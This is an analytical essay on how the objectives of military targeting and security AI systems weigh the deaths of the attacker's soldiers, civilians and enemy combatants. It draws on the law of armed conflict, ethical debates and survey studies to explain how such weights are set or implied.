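# Whose harms count in the objectives of military and security AI systems

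## How an objective puts a weight on a life

Armed forces, police and border agencies use artificial intelligence to find people and objects, rank them by importance or threat, plan operations and, in some weapons, attack. The designers of each system choose which results it should achieve and which it should avoid. When deaths are among those results, the design gives each death a weight against other deaths and against the success of the mission. Designers sometimes write that weight down as a number, but more often anyone who wants to know it must infer it from how the system operates.

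### The systems and the people

Target-finding software searches imagery, intercepted communications and other records for things to attack. The US military's Project Maven is a prominent example. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made strikes less harmful. Decision-support systems propose or rank targets or actions for a human to approve. Autonomous weapons select and engage targets themselves, though a 2023 Pentagon directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Combat simulators are virtual battlefields on which researchers train and test planning software. Police, border and watchlist tools flag people to be searched, refused entry or arrested.

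The weights remain in the software even when a human must approve its recommendations. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a human rights commission of the US Congress that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In those cases, the software's ranking of the options nearly determines the decision.

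The harm can fall on three groups. The first is the soldiers of the side that uses the system, whose deaths and injuries are called own-force losses. The second is enemy combatants, the members of the opposing forces whom the law allows that side to attack. This excludes soldiers who have surrendered or are unconscious from wounds. The third is civilians, who do not belong to armed forces and are not taking a direct part in the fighting. Ordinary police and border work involves officers and civilians but no enemy combatants, because nobody there is a lawful target simply for belonging to a group.

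### Prices and limits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, divide an AI system into a goal, or objective, and a procedure that computes the best behaviour for it. In a learning system, the objective is usually a reward function, the rule that gives the system points for outcomes during training. In other systems, it is a written specification or a list of limits. A weight on a life can enter an objective in five ways: as a term in a sum, as a hard limit, through a label that sorts people into groups, through an omission, or through a requirement that someone set before the system existed.

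The sum is the easiest to read. In its general form it is

$$\text{score} = M - w_o O - w_c C - w_e E$$

where M is the value of the mission's result, O, C and E are the expected deaths among own forces, civilians and enemy combatants, and each w is the weight on one death in that group. The ratios carry the meaning. If w_o is three times w_c, the formula treats the death of one soldier as equal to the deaths of three civilians. The enemy weight is often negative, so that the two minus signs make a plus and the system earns credit for each enemy death. Designers can get the same effect without any E in the formula, by counting destroyed targets, with the people in them, as part of M.

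Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, trained software in a wargame simulator to choose routes, weapons and timing for air strikes. The score gives 0.40 for destroying all of the target value and 0.35 for bringing back all of the crewed aircraft, with smaller terms for fuel, exposure to air defences, lost drones and decoys, and timing. If a mission has four crewed aircraft, losing one lowers the score by a quarter of 0.35, or 0.0875, which is as much as destroying about 22% of the target value adds. With six aircraft, the figure is about 15%. Both percentages are implied by the two weights, which Bagci and colleagues describe as "a modeling choice".

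A hard limit works differently. Its general form is

$$\text{maximise } M \quad \text{subject to} \quad C \le L$$

where L is the largest number of expected civilian deaths that the rule allows. Below L a civilian death has no price at all. Above L the price is infinite. With a limit of ten, a planner that follows the rule will accept ten expected deaths instead of none for the slightest gain in M, and will refuse the eleventh even if refusing loses the battle. (The best-known military threshold, the casualty cutoff value, is softer than this, since it sends a strike to a higher authority and does not forbid it.)

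Bagci and colleagues use limits as well as a sum. A mission violates the limits if fewer than 90% of the crewed aircraft survive, if one returns with less than 15% of its fuel, or if one enters closed airspace. Since each mission has only four or six crewed aircraft, a single loss is a violation. Because combat is uncertain, the limit has to be a probability, here 5% of missions, and its effect depends on whether it applies to the average across situations or to each situation separately. They illustrate this with two equally likely situations, A and B. A cautious plan scores 0.8 in both and never violates a limit in A, but violates one 10% of the time in B. Standing down scores 0.3 and violates nothing. If the 5% applies to the average, the cautious plan is allowed in both situations. If it applies to each situation separately, the planner must stand down in B, and the average score drops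 from 0.80 to 0.55. These limits protect aircraft, not civilians, but the arithmetic would be the same for civilians, so a limit on average deaths across a campaign would allow the deaths to be concentrated in one town.

Training can also turn a limit back into a price. In one standard method that Bagci and colleagues tested, the learner maximises

$$J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d)$$

where J_R is the expected score, J_C the share of missions that break a limit, d the share allowed and λ a penalty. Before each update the program raises λ if violations ran above the allowed share and lowers it if they ran below. If λ settles, its value is roughly the amount of mission score that the learner will give up to avoid one more violation. So a planner whose designers wrote only a limit can still end up with a finite weight, and it is one that nobody chose.

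### Labels, omissions and requirements

Both forms take the head counts as given, but those counts depend on how each person is labelled. Suppose planners expect a strike to kill six people besides its target, and the limit is five civilians. If the software labels all six as civilians, the rule blocks the strike. If it labels two of them as fighters, the civilian count falls to four and the strike passes, with the weights and the limit unchanged. In the sum form, each person relabelled as a fighter removes a penalty of w_c from the score and may add a gain for an enemy death. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions with detailed rules on attacks, requires an attacker in doubt about a person's status to treat that person as a civilian. In software, how a doubtful case is labelled depends on the threshold the designers set.

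Leaving something out of an objective gives it a weight of zero. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) pointed out that an objective of the form "perform task X" may lead a system to disrupt everything around the task for a tiny advantage in it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Law Informs Code* (2022), made the stronger claim that an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the machine's objective includes only some of them, and resources are limited, so more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. If the optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could still improve its score by lowering a missing attribute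 and using the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

The theorem depends on that trade-off. Where sparing civilians doesn't make the mission less likely to succeed, leaving them out of the objective may do no harm, and real planning tools fall well short of perfect optimisation. But military planners face the trade-off all the time, whenever a larger bomb or an earlier strike makes success more likely. The air-strike planner of Bagci and colleagues has no term for civilians in its score or its limits, though commanders could draw the closed airspace around a city. The same study gives a rough measure of the effect of leaving something out of the score. The minimum fuel level and the closed airspace appear only in the limits, and a learner trained on the score alone earned the highest score but broke at least one limit in 44% of its test missions. Some of those violations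 were lost aircraft, which the score did penalise, so omission does not explain the whole figure.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, divide the life of a system into four stages: plan, design, develop and deploy. The buyer and the designers set the objectives in the first stage and the specific requirements in the second, before anyone builds anything. Suppose a contract demands a certain number of proposed targets per day and sets no limit on wrong ones. The developers will then meet that number, however many of the targets are wrong. Assaad and Dorsey warn of this sort of outcome, in which developers tune systems for technical performance and not for compliance with the law. They also say that designers rarely build safeguards for estimating civilian harm into the architecture, and that doing so is arguably impossible. If it is impossible, the requirement has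 to bind the people and procedures around the software. Requirements can also become outdated, as Assaad and Dorsey describe. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later used it for targeting, which its original legal review may not have covered.

### Reading a weight out of a choice

Where no formula exists, choices can stand in for one. Suppose planners can attack a target in two ways with the same military gain. They expect an air strike to kill six civilians and no soldiers. They expect a raid on the ground to kill one civilian and two of their own soldiers. If they prefer the strike, and if the sum form describes their preference, then

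$$6w_c < w_c + 2w_o, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{w_o}{w_c} > 2.5$$

Choosing the strike amounts to valuing one soldier's life at more than 2.5 civilian lives, and choosing the raid amounts to valuing it at less. The implied weight is the relative value of the two groups' lives that would make the choice the best one.

A single choice only puts a bound on the planners' ratio. If the same planners would switch to the raid once the strike's expected toll reached nine civilians, their ratio would lie between 2.5 and 4. A single choice also doesn't show what kind of rule the planners followed. Planners who had a limit of ten civilian deaths, and otherwise wanted only to keep their soldiers alive, would pick the strike too. But they would also pick a strike that killed ten civilians over a raid that killed one soldier and no civilians, because their rule gives no weight to civilian deaths within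 the limit.

An implied weight describes a choice and is not evidence of what anyone believed. The planners may have had no troops within reach, never seen the estimates, or doubted that the raid would work. If the raid's lower chance of success reduces mission value by D, the strike is the better choice whenever 5w_c < 2w_o + D. Planners who count soldiers and civilians equally would still choose the strike if D is worth more than three lives.

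A real decision may not provide enough information to calculate the weight. In *Remarks on the Death of Islamic State of Iraq and Syria*, Biden (2022) said that he had sent special forces after the group's leader, Abu Ibrahim al-Hashimi al-Qurayshi, instead of bombing the house in Syria where al-Qurayshi lived among families. He said that the raid put American troops "at a much greater risk" in order to minimise civilian casualties. This suggests a lower weight on soldiers relative to civilians than a strike would have implied. But Biden gave no casualty estimates, so there is no ratio to compute, and the two options did not offer quite the same gain, since a raid could have captured al-Qurayshi alive. According to the Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Legal Obligation to Take Precautions to Minimize Civilian Harm*, the troops spent nearly an hour calling on residents by loudspeaker to leave.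 Al-Qurayshi then set off a bomb that killed him, his wife and two children, and another child died after his lieutenant and the lieutenant's wife fired on the troops, as PBS's *After criticism of airstrikes, U.S. frames raid on Islamic State leader* recounts. The implied weight depends on what the planners expected when they chose, so these deaths do not change it.

Researchers can ask software the same kind of question. In *The Prompt War* (2025), a language model's score for launching an invasion fell by 7.6 points when expected deaths among the invading troops were high, and by 5.7 points when civilian deaths were high.

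Someone still has to supply the weights when software does the planning. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes two established methods. In one, a human states preferences in advance and the software applies them. In the other, the software removes every option that some alternative equals or beats on every criterion, and a human chooses from the rest. The strike and the raid would both remain, since each is better for one group. Both methods need human input, and a simulation that runs large numbers of battles may not have a human available to give it.

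### The legal minimum

The law of armed conflict sets minimum requirements through three rules in Additional Protocol I. One of these rules, distinction (Articles 48 and 51), requires the parties to direct their operations only against military objectives and forbids them to make civilians the object of attack, except while those civilians take a direct part in hostilities. In an AI system's objective, distinction corresponds to a hard constraint that no military gain can outweigh.

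Proportionality covers the civilians whom an attack on a lawful target will harm incidentally. Article 51(5)(b), which Article 57 repeats as an instruction to planners, prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This limit has no fixed number, because the permitted harm rises with the advantage. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) explains that an attacker must assign "a value or weight" to the expected harm and balance it against the weight of the advantage, but that no mechanical formula can settle whether the harm is excessive. The commander must judge that reasonably and in good faith. Military manuals treat bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city as excessive, and hitting an ammunition depot beside a farmer ploughing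 a field as acceptable. Cases between these extremes leave a lot of room for judgment. In 2010 Germany's federal prosecutor declined to bring charges over a NATO strike in Afghanistan on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen, reasoning that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been out of proportion to the advantage.

Article 57 imposes a separate duty to take precautions. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and they must warn civilians when circumstances permit. An attack can therefore pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful. If planners expect a strike to kill one civilian and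 could feasibly get the same result with a smaller bomb that kills none, they have to use the smaller bomb. A limit on civilian deaths cannot express this duty by itself, because it gives no reason to reduce deaths that are already below the limit. An objective that followed Article 57 would need to include a penalty for every expected civilian death. The size of the penalty depends on the word "feasible", which many states read as what is practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations. Those considerations can include the safety of the attacker's own soldiers, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much it should count.

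The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but customary law also binds them. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) concludes from state practice that the proportionality rule is customary law in both wars between states and civil wars. *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) treats the duties of constant care and feasible precautions as customary law too.

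Police work falls under human rights law, which is stricter than the law of war. Gillard notes that officers may use lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary for a legitimate aim and strictly proportionate to it. The allowance for incidental deaths in war therefore does not apply to a tool that flags a traveller or a suspect, even if the same company sells the same software to an army.

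## Civilians against the attacker's own soldiers

Under the proportionality rule, attackers weigh harm to civilians against military advantage. The rule does not mention the attacker's own soldiers, but methods that spare civilians often endanger soldiers, who have to go closer, wait longer or give a warning before they fire. Bohrer and Osiel (2013), in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, describe this trade-off in Afghanistan. In 2009 NATO cut back its use of air support in favour of daily contact with the population, and more of its soldiers died. NATO then moved back towards air power, partly because of public discontent over those deaths, and civilian casualties rose.

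### What the rule leaves open

The proportionality rule provides no common unit for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. In 2000, a committee that had reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal listed four questions the rule leaves open: what relative values to give the advantage and the harm, what to count in each total, over what time and area to measure them, and how far commanders must expose their own forces to danger to limit civilian casualties. *The Principle of Proportionality* (2012) reproduces the list.

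Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, made the same complaint more bluntly. *Collateral kids* (Provost and Wijenayake, 2024) quotes him as saying that the rule gives neither the equation nor the "exchange rate", and that as a lawyer he needs numbers to instruct soldiers. Anyone writing an objective for planning software also needs those numbers.

The law also seems to set two incompatible requirements. A US military tribunal held after the Second World War that an army may use the force it needs to win with the least possible loss of time, life and money. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to minimise civilian deaths. *Force Protection and Constant Care in the Laws of War*, a seminar abstract from IBEI, a research institute in Barcelona, points out that an attacker cannot minimise both soldiers' and civilians' deaths when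 fewer deaths in one group mean more in the other. A planner could first make civilian deaths as low as possible and then choose the remaining option that loses the fewest soldiers, reverse that order, or weigh the two together. Military necessity is always subject to the laws of war, which favours putting civilians first. But Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, and what is feasible can depend on the risk to soldiers.

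### Legal routes for soldiers' safety

Lawyers have not settled whether the proportionality test should include the safety of the attacker's own soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) devoted a session of an expert meeting to the question.

On one reading, military advantage includes the safety of the attacker's soldiers. When Australia ratified the Protocol, it declared that it understood the term to include "the security of attacking forces", and New Zealand made a similar declaration. Under this reading, every soldier saved adds to M, the value of the mission's result, and so raises the number of civilian deaths an attack is allowed to cause. *The Principle of Proportionality* gives the example of an enemy tank. Destroying the tank while it fires on troops protects those troops as well as removing the tank, a gain that is absent if the tank is only driving through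 a village. Commanders seem to think this way. According to the Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025), they almost always assign a high military advantage to strikes that answer an unexpected attack on their troops.

*Do Soldiers' Lives Matter?* (Ziegler and Otzari, 2012) describes a case that makes this reading hard to reject outright. The enemy is about to launch a remote-controlled missile at a unit of soldiers from among civilians, and the only benefit of destroying the missile is that the soldiers survive. If their survival is not a military advantage, any expected civilian death is excessive, and the unit must let the missile hit it. Many practitioners still resist the reading. According to Provost and Wijenayake, they worry that counting combatants' lives as part of the military advantage offsets the protection of civilians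 that the rule exists to provide.

Soldiers' safety can also limit an attacker's duty to take precautions. Many states, including Britain, count military considerations when deciding which precautions are feasible, so a precaution that would get many soldiers killed may not be feasible. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol warns against counting everything that affects an operation's success, because attackers could then neglect their humanitarian duties.

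These two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a strike would kill eight civilians, and destroying the target would by itself justify only five deaths. If saving soldiers counts as a military advantage, it can make up the difference and make the strike lawful. If soldiers' safety affects only which precautions are feasible, it can excuse the attackers from sending troops instead of aircraft, but the strike is still excessive and they have to give it up.

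The strictest reading gives soldiers' safety no place in either test. The report of a 2005 expert meeting in Geneva includes the view that an army must never protect its own forces at the expense of civilians. Ziegler and Otzari found that this reading can permit more harm to civilians, because if soldiers' deaths count for nothing, planners cannot subtract them from the advantage of a ground attack. If a target is worth 10 and the army's losses would amount to 4, the true advantage is 6, but the strict reading compares civilian harm with 10.

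### Soldiers first

In 2005, the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin proposed a code of ethics for fighting terrorism that ranks the state's duties to protect lives. Civilians under the state's control come first, whether or not they are citizens, followed by its soldiers and then by civilians outside its control. They argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and often a conscript, so the state needs a compelling reason for each risk it imposes on soldiers. In their view, defending the state's own civilians is such a reason, but sparing a terrorist's neighbours is not, because the state did not put them there and does not govern the place. Kasher concludes that if a building holds both terrorists and civilians, and storming it would endanger soldiers, the state must bomb it even if that would kill many civilians. Bohrer and Osiel note that Kasher and Yadlin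 do not consider whether the answer should change when the extra risk to the soldiers is slight.

Ziegler and Otzari set out what follows from so absolute a ranking. Writing ≻ for "outweighs", the argument runs

$$\text{target} \succ \text{some risk to soldiers} \succ \text{any risk to foreign civilians}$$

and therefore the target outweighs any risk to foreign civilians. Every target worth endangering one soldier for would justify any number of civilian deaths, and nothing would be left of proportionality. Defenders of the ranking could escape by making it a finite ratio, such as twenty civilians to one soldier. Then a limit exists again, but they have to say why it is twenty.

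The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer objected in 2009 that the argument for the code does not depend on the enemy being terrorists. If "enemy combatants" replaced "terrorists", the argument would favour "our" soldiers over "their" civilians in any war. Kasher has also had to defend the code's legality, arguing that customary law follows the conduct of civilised states and that Israel, at the forefront of the fight against terror, helps to make it. Bohrer and Osiel answer that a customary rule changes only when most states accept the change, and that the United States rejects this change. Israel denied having adopted the code in its 2008–2009 Gaza operation and said that it had taken precautions at the risk of its soldiers' lives.

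The nearest official text is a 2004 British manual, which says that the proportionality rule does not itself require an attacker to accept more risk. British doctrine in 1996 had said that commanders might sometimes have to. Bohrer and Osiel liken the manual to the code. But the manual adds that if a practically possible alternative would reduce the danger to civilians, the attacker may have to accept the added risk as the only proportionate way to attack. Kasher and Yadlin would not require a soldier to accept that risk.

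### Civilians first

Margalit and Walzer argue that soldiers should not shift their risk onto civilians of either side, because soldiers, unlike civilians, are trained to injure others and protect themselves. They hold that war should be a contest between armies that leaves both peoples able to live on afterwards. They consider civilian deaths truly incidental only if soldiers try to avoid them, and they treat the risks that soldiers accept as the evidence that they tried. In their view, troops who come under fire from a rooftop should get close enough to see who is inside or to aim at the gunmen, rather than call in an air strike on the building.

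A strict priority for civilians has the same logical flaw as a strict priority for soldiers. If any risk to civilians outweighs any risk to soldiers, then a target worth some civilian deaths is worth any number of soldiers' deaths. Margalit and Walzer avoid this result by exempting soldiers from suicidal risks and from risks that would make the mission all but impossible.

Bohrer and Osiel object that the restraint may harm the attacker's own civilians. Suppose the enemy fires mortars from a neighbourhood at a town across the border. Taking the neighbourhood house by house spares the people who live there, but it is slower than bombing, so the town stays under fire for longer. One possible reply comes from David Luban, another philosopher in the debate, who argues that soldiers have a special duty to protect their own civilians from the enemy but must protect all civilians from the violence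 they inflict themselves. The disagreement is then about whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. People who judge actions only by their consequences will say it is not, and will give the deaths in the town full weight.

Another difficulty is that conscripts never agreed to the risk. This weakens the claim that soldiers gave up their right to life by joining, but it has less effect on the argument from training and weapons, which conscripts also have.

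### Equal lives and the risk transfer ratio

Luban holds that all lives have equal value and turns this into a test. Compare a distant method of attack, such as bombing, with a close one, such as a ground assault. The risk transfer ratio is the extra risk to civilians from the distant method divided by the risk it spares soldiers:

$$R = \frac{C_{\text{distant}} - C_{\text{close}}}{O_{\text{close}} - O_{\text{distant}}}$$

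Here C and O are expected deaths among civilians and own forces. For the strike and the raid in the previous section, R is (6 − 1) / (2 − 0), or 2.5, which is also the bound on the implied weight. The two match in general because, if the military gain is the same, the distant method is better only when w_o/w_c is greater than R. So Luban's rule that R may not exceed 1 means that planners may not value a soldier's life above a civilian's. He also considers a stricter standard, under which soldiers should accept ratios well below 1 because protecting others is their vocation. But he says the law cannot demand heroism, so a ratio of 1 may be acceptable.

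Luban expects to agree with Margalit and Walzer in practice, because modern soldiers have armour, training and medical support, so fighting at close range adds little to their risk compared with the risk it spares civilians. Bohrer and Osiel reply that soldiers are often in greater danger than civilians, because the enemy may hunt them down and their own army may prosecute them if they flee. That is true of the total danger, but R depends on the difference in danger between two methods, and a soldier who is in great danger either way may add little to it by going closer. It is harder to answer their objection that Luban counts the pledge never to leave a fallen comrade among the soldier's advantages, while his own rule would forbid a rescue that saved one soldier but was expected to kill two civilians.

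Soldiers also have value as military assets, since an army needs them to fight. Luban refuses to add this to their value as human beings, which he calls double counting. Treating a soldier as an asset means accepting that the soldier may have to die for the mission. Bohrer and Osiel respond with the example of a plot to assassinate an army's chief of staff, which the army can stop only by attacking first. They think more than one civilian death could be acceptable to save the chief. The example shows that a soldier's usefulness matters, but not that it should be added to the soldier's value as a person, because the chief's importance to the war could justify the attack even if the chief's life were given no weight. Bohrer and Osiel's own proposal keeps the two values separate. It counts a soldier's usefulness as military advantage, which changes from mission to mission, and treats the soldier's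 worth as a person as a constant that limits the risk an army may ask the soldier to take for civilians.

Governments also have a political reason to protect soldiers, since military deaths can turn voters against a war. Luban excludes this from the test because the advantage is too indirect. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, who gives soldiers and enemy civilians roughly equal weight, would count it if falling support were likely to bring defeat. The political argument may not favour soldiers, however. Dill, Sagan and Valentino note in *Inconstant Care* (2022) that, on prevailing theories, casualties among both soldiers and civilians reduce support for a war in Western democracies.

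Ziegler and Otzari sort the debate into five positions, according to the value each gives a soldier's life relative to an enemy civilian's and whether the reason for that value is intrinsic, instrumental or both. Two planners who agree on a ratio for one task could therefore disagree on the next, because a value based on usefulness changes with the unit's task. Ziegler and Otzari favour a value based on both reasons, with the instrumental one limited to the current operation. They exclude effects on public opinion, which nobody can tie to the operation's result.

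### Different answers at different levels of command

Bohrer and Osiel think each of the three camps is right about one level of war. In their view, current law always requires soldiers to accept some real risk to protect civilians, but how much depends on the target, the urgency and the available technology. The time and information available to judge these factors vary with rank.

At the strategic level, governments decide whether and how to go to war. Nobody can predict civilian deaths at that stage, because they depend on how each side responds to the other. The state also has constitutional duties to its soldiers. For both reasons, Bohrer and Osiel allow Kasher and Yadlin's priorities more influence at this level, subject to the separate rule that self-defence must be proportionate to the attack that provoked it. Operational commanders, who plan campaigns and choose between aircraft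 and ground troops, can roughly compare risks, so Luban's approach suits them. At the tactical level, a soldier has seconds to act and a strong impulse to save friends. A simple rule in favour of civilians, like Margalit and Walzer's, counteracts that impulse better than a calculation would.

Bohrer and Osiel find support in the Yugoslavia committee's treatment of a NATO pilot who hit a civilian train twice while attacking a bridge. The committee asked whether the pilot, who also had to keep the aircraft safe from surrounding threats, had been reckless in trying to avoid the train, rather than weighing the bridge against the passengers. Its members disagreed about the second hit. Bohrer and Osiel think the right test for a tactical decision is whether the pilot did everything reasonable for civilians short of abandoning the mission or committing suicide.

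However, decisions at a higher level can limit the options at a lower one. A government that puts its soldiers first may send only aircraft to a war, which leaves the operational commander no ground option to compare with bombing. The commander must still refuse a strike whose expected harm is excessive, but can no longer choose the method that would better protect civilians. A division by rank also complicates software design. If a headquarters and a platoon used the same planning tool with the same weights, on this view at least one of them would be using the wrong weights.

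### Whether a child should weigh more

So far each civilian has counted the same. Provost and Wijenayake argue that the law requires attackers to give more weight to a child. They imagine a drone crew watching a rebel leader in a house with seven other people, and ask what should change when the crew learns that six are children under ten at a birthday party. In the notation of the sum, one term for civilians becomes two,

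$$w_a A + w_k K, \quad w_k > w_a$$

where A and K are the expected deaths of adults and children.

They argue partly from the law as a whole. The Geneva Conventions and the Protocol give children special protection in other settings, such as evacuation from besieged areas. The law also already ranks objects, so destroying a historic bridge weighs more than destroying an ordinary one. They also argue from practice, using published accounts and ten anonymous interviews with serving and retired military personnel from five countries, including Israel, India and Canada. Nobody they interviewed seemed indifferent to the presence of children. An Israeli military lawyer told them that targeted killings had been subject to "a basic rule that you cannot kill children", though they add that the war that began in October 2023 changed what Israel would accept. Ten interviews cannot establish the practice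 of states, and restraint may reflect fear of a public backlash rather than a sense of legal duty.

Many lawyers reply that all lives count equally, and that grading civilians eventually makes some count less than others. Provost and Wijenayake answer that extra weight for children takes nothing from adults and only increases the number of attacks that commanders must reconsider. That is true when commanders are deciding whether to carry out a given attack, but not when planners are choosing between attacks. If one child counts as five adults, a possibility Reisner raised in his complaint, planners should prefer a strike that kills four adults to one that kills a single child, so the weighting leaves those adults worse off.

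Recognising children is also difficult. An Indian officer told the researchers that nobody can look out for them while bullets are flying. People disagree even when they have time and cameras. In 2010 a US drone team in Afghanistan followed three trucks near the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province. One analyst took "adolescent" to mean aged 7 to 13 and another said 9 to 14, and the strike order did not mention possible children. The attack killed between 16 and 23 people and wounded children aged 5, 12 and 14. Provost and Wijenayake limit their rule to cases where the attacker could reasonably know that children are present. They do not say how much more weight harm to a child should get, and giving it more weight still leaves no fixed way to compare it with a military advantage.

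### What people choose

If experts agreed on the right balance, designers could ask them for it. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking participants how much incidental harm to civilians was legitimate in two wartime scenarios. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* gives the sample as 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 US citizens. The researchers looked for agreement among the experts, sensitivity to relevant facts, and resistance to bias.

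The academics and the officers did well on sensitivity, but the lay people did not. An earlier experiment with 331 legal experts, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, also found that judgments about targeted killings responded to relevant facts. But in *Unreliable Protection*, neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. So experts broadly know which facts should raise or lower the permitted toll, but they disagree about the toll itself. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said that nobody can say what coefficient should be used to convert military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths. If an army took its coefficient from a panel of experts, the number would depend on who was on the panel.

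Amichai Cohen, a lawyer at the institute, concludes that the rule should focus on the process before an attack and on investigation after it. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical paper on the study, proposes approaching the problem through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who decides. Neither proposal specifies how much weight a planner should give to harm to civilians relative to harm to the attacker's own soldiers. Bohrer and Osiel had already warned that commanders can still overvalue their own soldiers when they follow careful procedures.

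Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to weigh civilian deaths against the deaths of soldiers, rather than against the value of a target as in the scenarios above. OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force* describes the three survey experiments they ran in August 2014 on a large representative sample. *Not Just a War Theory* reports that most respondents would risk the deaths of American soldiers to avert a larger number of foreign civilian deaths, so most did not give soldiers absolute priority. But the researchers also found a heavy bias towards protecting American soldiers, which suggests that for many respondents the ratio w_o/w_c is finite and well above Luban's limit of 1.

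Nationality also affects how people weigh deaths, separately from whether the dead are soldiers or civilians. *Weighing Lives in War* used a fictional US operation in Afghanistan and found that Americans were significantly more willing to accept the incidental deaths of foreign civilians than of American ones. Margalit and Walzer's principle rules out treating the two groups differently.

Critics doubt that surveys can reveal what the law requires. In Just Security, the military law scholars Blank, Corn and Jensen objected that respondents to a similar public survey were told almost nothing about the choice of weapon, its blast radius or other chances to hit the target, and had no experience using such information. The survey's author replied there that real decisions do often depend on context, but that the study was about lay people's judgments. The complaint about inexperience has less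 force against *Unreliable Protection*, since the officers in that study disagreed too.

### When no soldier is at risk

Unmanned weapons remove the soldier from one side of the comparison. NATO bombed Serbia from high altitude in 1999 to keep its aircrews out of danger. Suppose now that a drone can attack from high altitude, with three expected civilian deaths, or from low altitude, with one expected civilian death and a 30% chance of losing the drone. If both attacks are equally likely to destroy the target, the high one is better only when

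$$2w_c < 0.3\,m$$

where m is the value of the drone. The weight on soldiers has dropped out, and with it the disagreement about how high it should be. Kasher and Yadlin excuse soldiers from sparing civilians only when doing so would endanger soldiers, so even their code now favours the low attack. In Luban's ratio the denominator is zero, and the extra risk to civilians buys no safety for anyone.

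Drones could weaken the case for accepting civilian deaths to protect soldiers, but only if the method that spares civilians is also unmanned. If the alternative to a drone strike is a raid by troops, the raid still puts soldiers in danger, and the drone makes that danger look more avoidable than before. Drones could therefore strengthen the case for accepting civilian deaths in that comparison. Stefan Oeter, a German international lawyer, anticipated this effect. He argued that the more technology a belligerent has for keeping its personnel out of danger, the more incidental damage it will tend to find justified if that spares its soldiers.

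Even when a drone crew is out of danger, soldiers elsewhere may depend on its strike. The crew of the drone over Uruzgan was in Nevada, but it was supporting a ground force, and intercepted radio traffic suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack that force. Protecting soldiers was therefore still a factor in the decision. A US military investigation later concluded that everyone in the targeted trucks was a civilian.

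In other cases, only the target's military value can justify civilian deaths. The Lieber Institute describes a commander who is about to kill a senior enemy leader with a Reaper drone on a rural road when the leader stops to pick up a hitchhiker. Waiting until the hitchhiker gets out would endanger no soldier, so the commander can't cite a pilot's safety as a reason to fire sooner. The strike could still be lawful if the leader is important enough. Margalit and Walzer's test of intention needs adjusting for such cases, because a remote crew has no risk to accept. Daniel Statman, an Israeli philosopher whose view is close to theirs, says that soldiers must try to spare civilians even if that means giving up certain missions. A remote crew can meet that standard by accepting a delay or the loss of a drone or the target.

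Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, holds that the survival of personnel "and equipment" is a proper part of military advantage, so saving a drone could count. Bohrer and Osiel distinguish a soldier's usefulness from the soldier's worth as a person, and a drone has only usefulness. Its loss can therefore reduce the advantage of an attack, but it has no right to life that could limit the precautions an army must take. The advantage must also be concrete and direct. A drone that troops need in the next hour and can't replace by then would meet that condition more easily than one whose loss would only cost money.

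An army with few drones will answer that it cannot feasibly lose one to spare each civilian. The argument has some force when the loss would leave other people unprotected. If the only concern is the drone's cost, the army is weighing civilian lives against equipment. In the example above, an army that chooses the high attack values each civilian life at less than 15% of a drone. The air-strike planner of Bagci and colleagues gives civilian lives no value, since its score includes a penalty for lost drones but none for civilian deaths. Outside any airspace that its users have closed, it would rank saving one drone above sparing any number of civilians.

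## What enemy combatants' lives count for

An objective can penalize an enemy combatant's death, reward it or leave it out. US targeting doctrine leaves most of these deaths out. The glossary of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) limits collateral damage to unintended harm to people and objects that "would not be lawful military targets". Unintended harm to combatants is called "additional damage", and planners exclude it from the casualty estimate they compare with the casualty cutoff value.

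The casualty estimate includes some members of the enemy's forces. It counts civilians and "noncombatants", which the glossary defines as military medics, chaplains and people out of combat, including prisoners and the wounded. If a strike on a command post would also hit four civilians, two wounded fighters on stretchers and fifteen healthy fighters whom nobody meant to attack, the estimate would be six. It would still be six with fifty healthy fighters, because they have a weight of zero, while a wounded fighter counts as much as a civilian.

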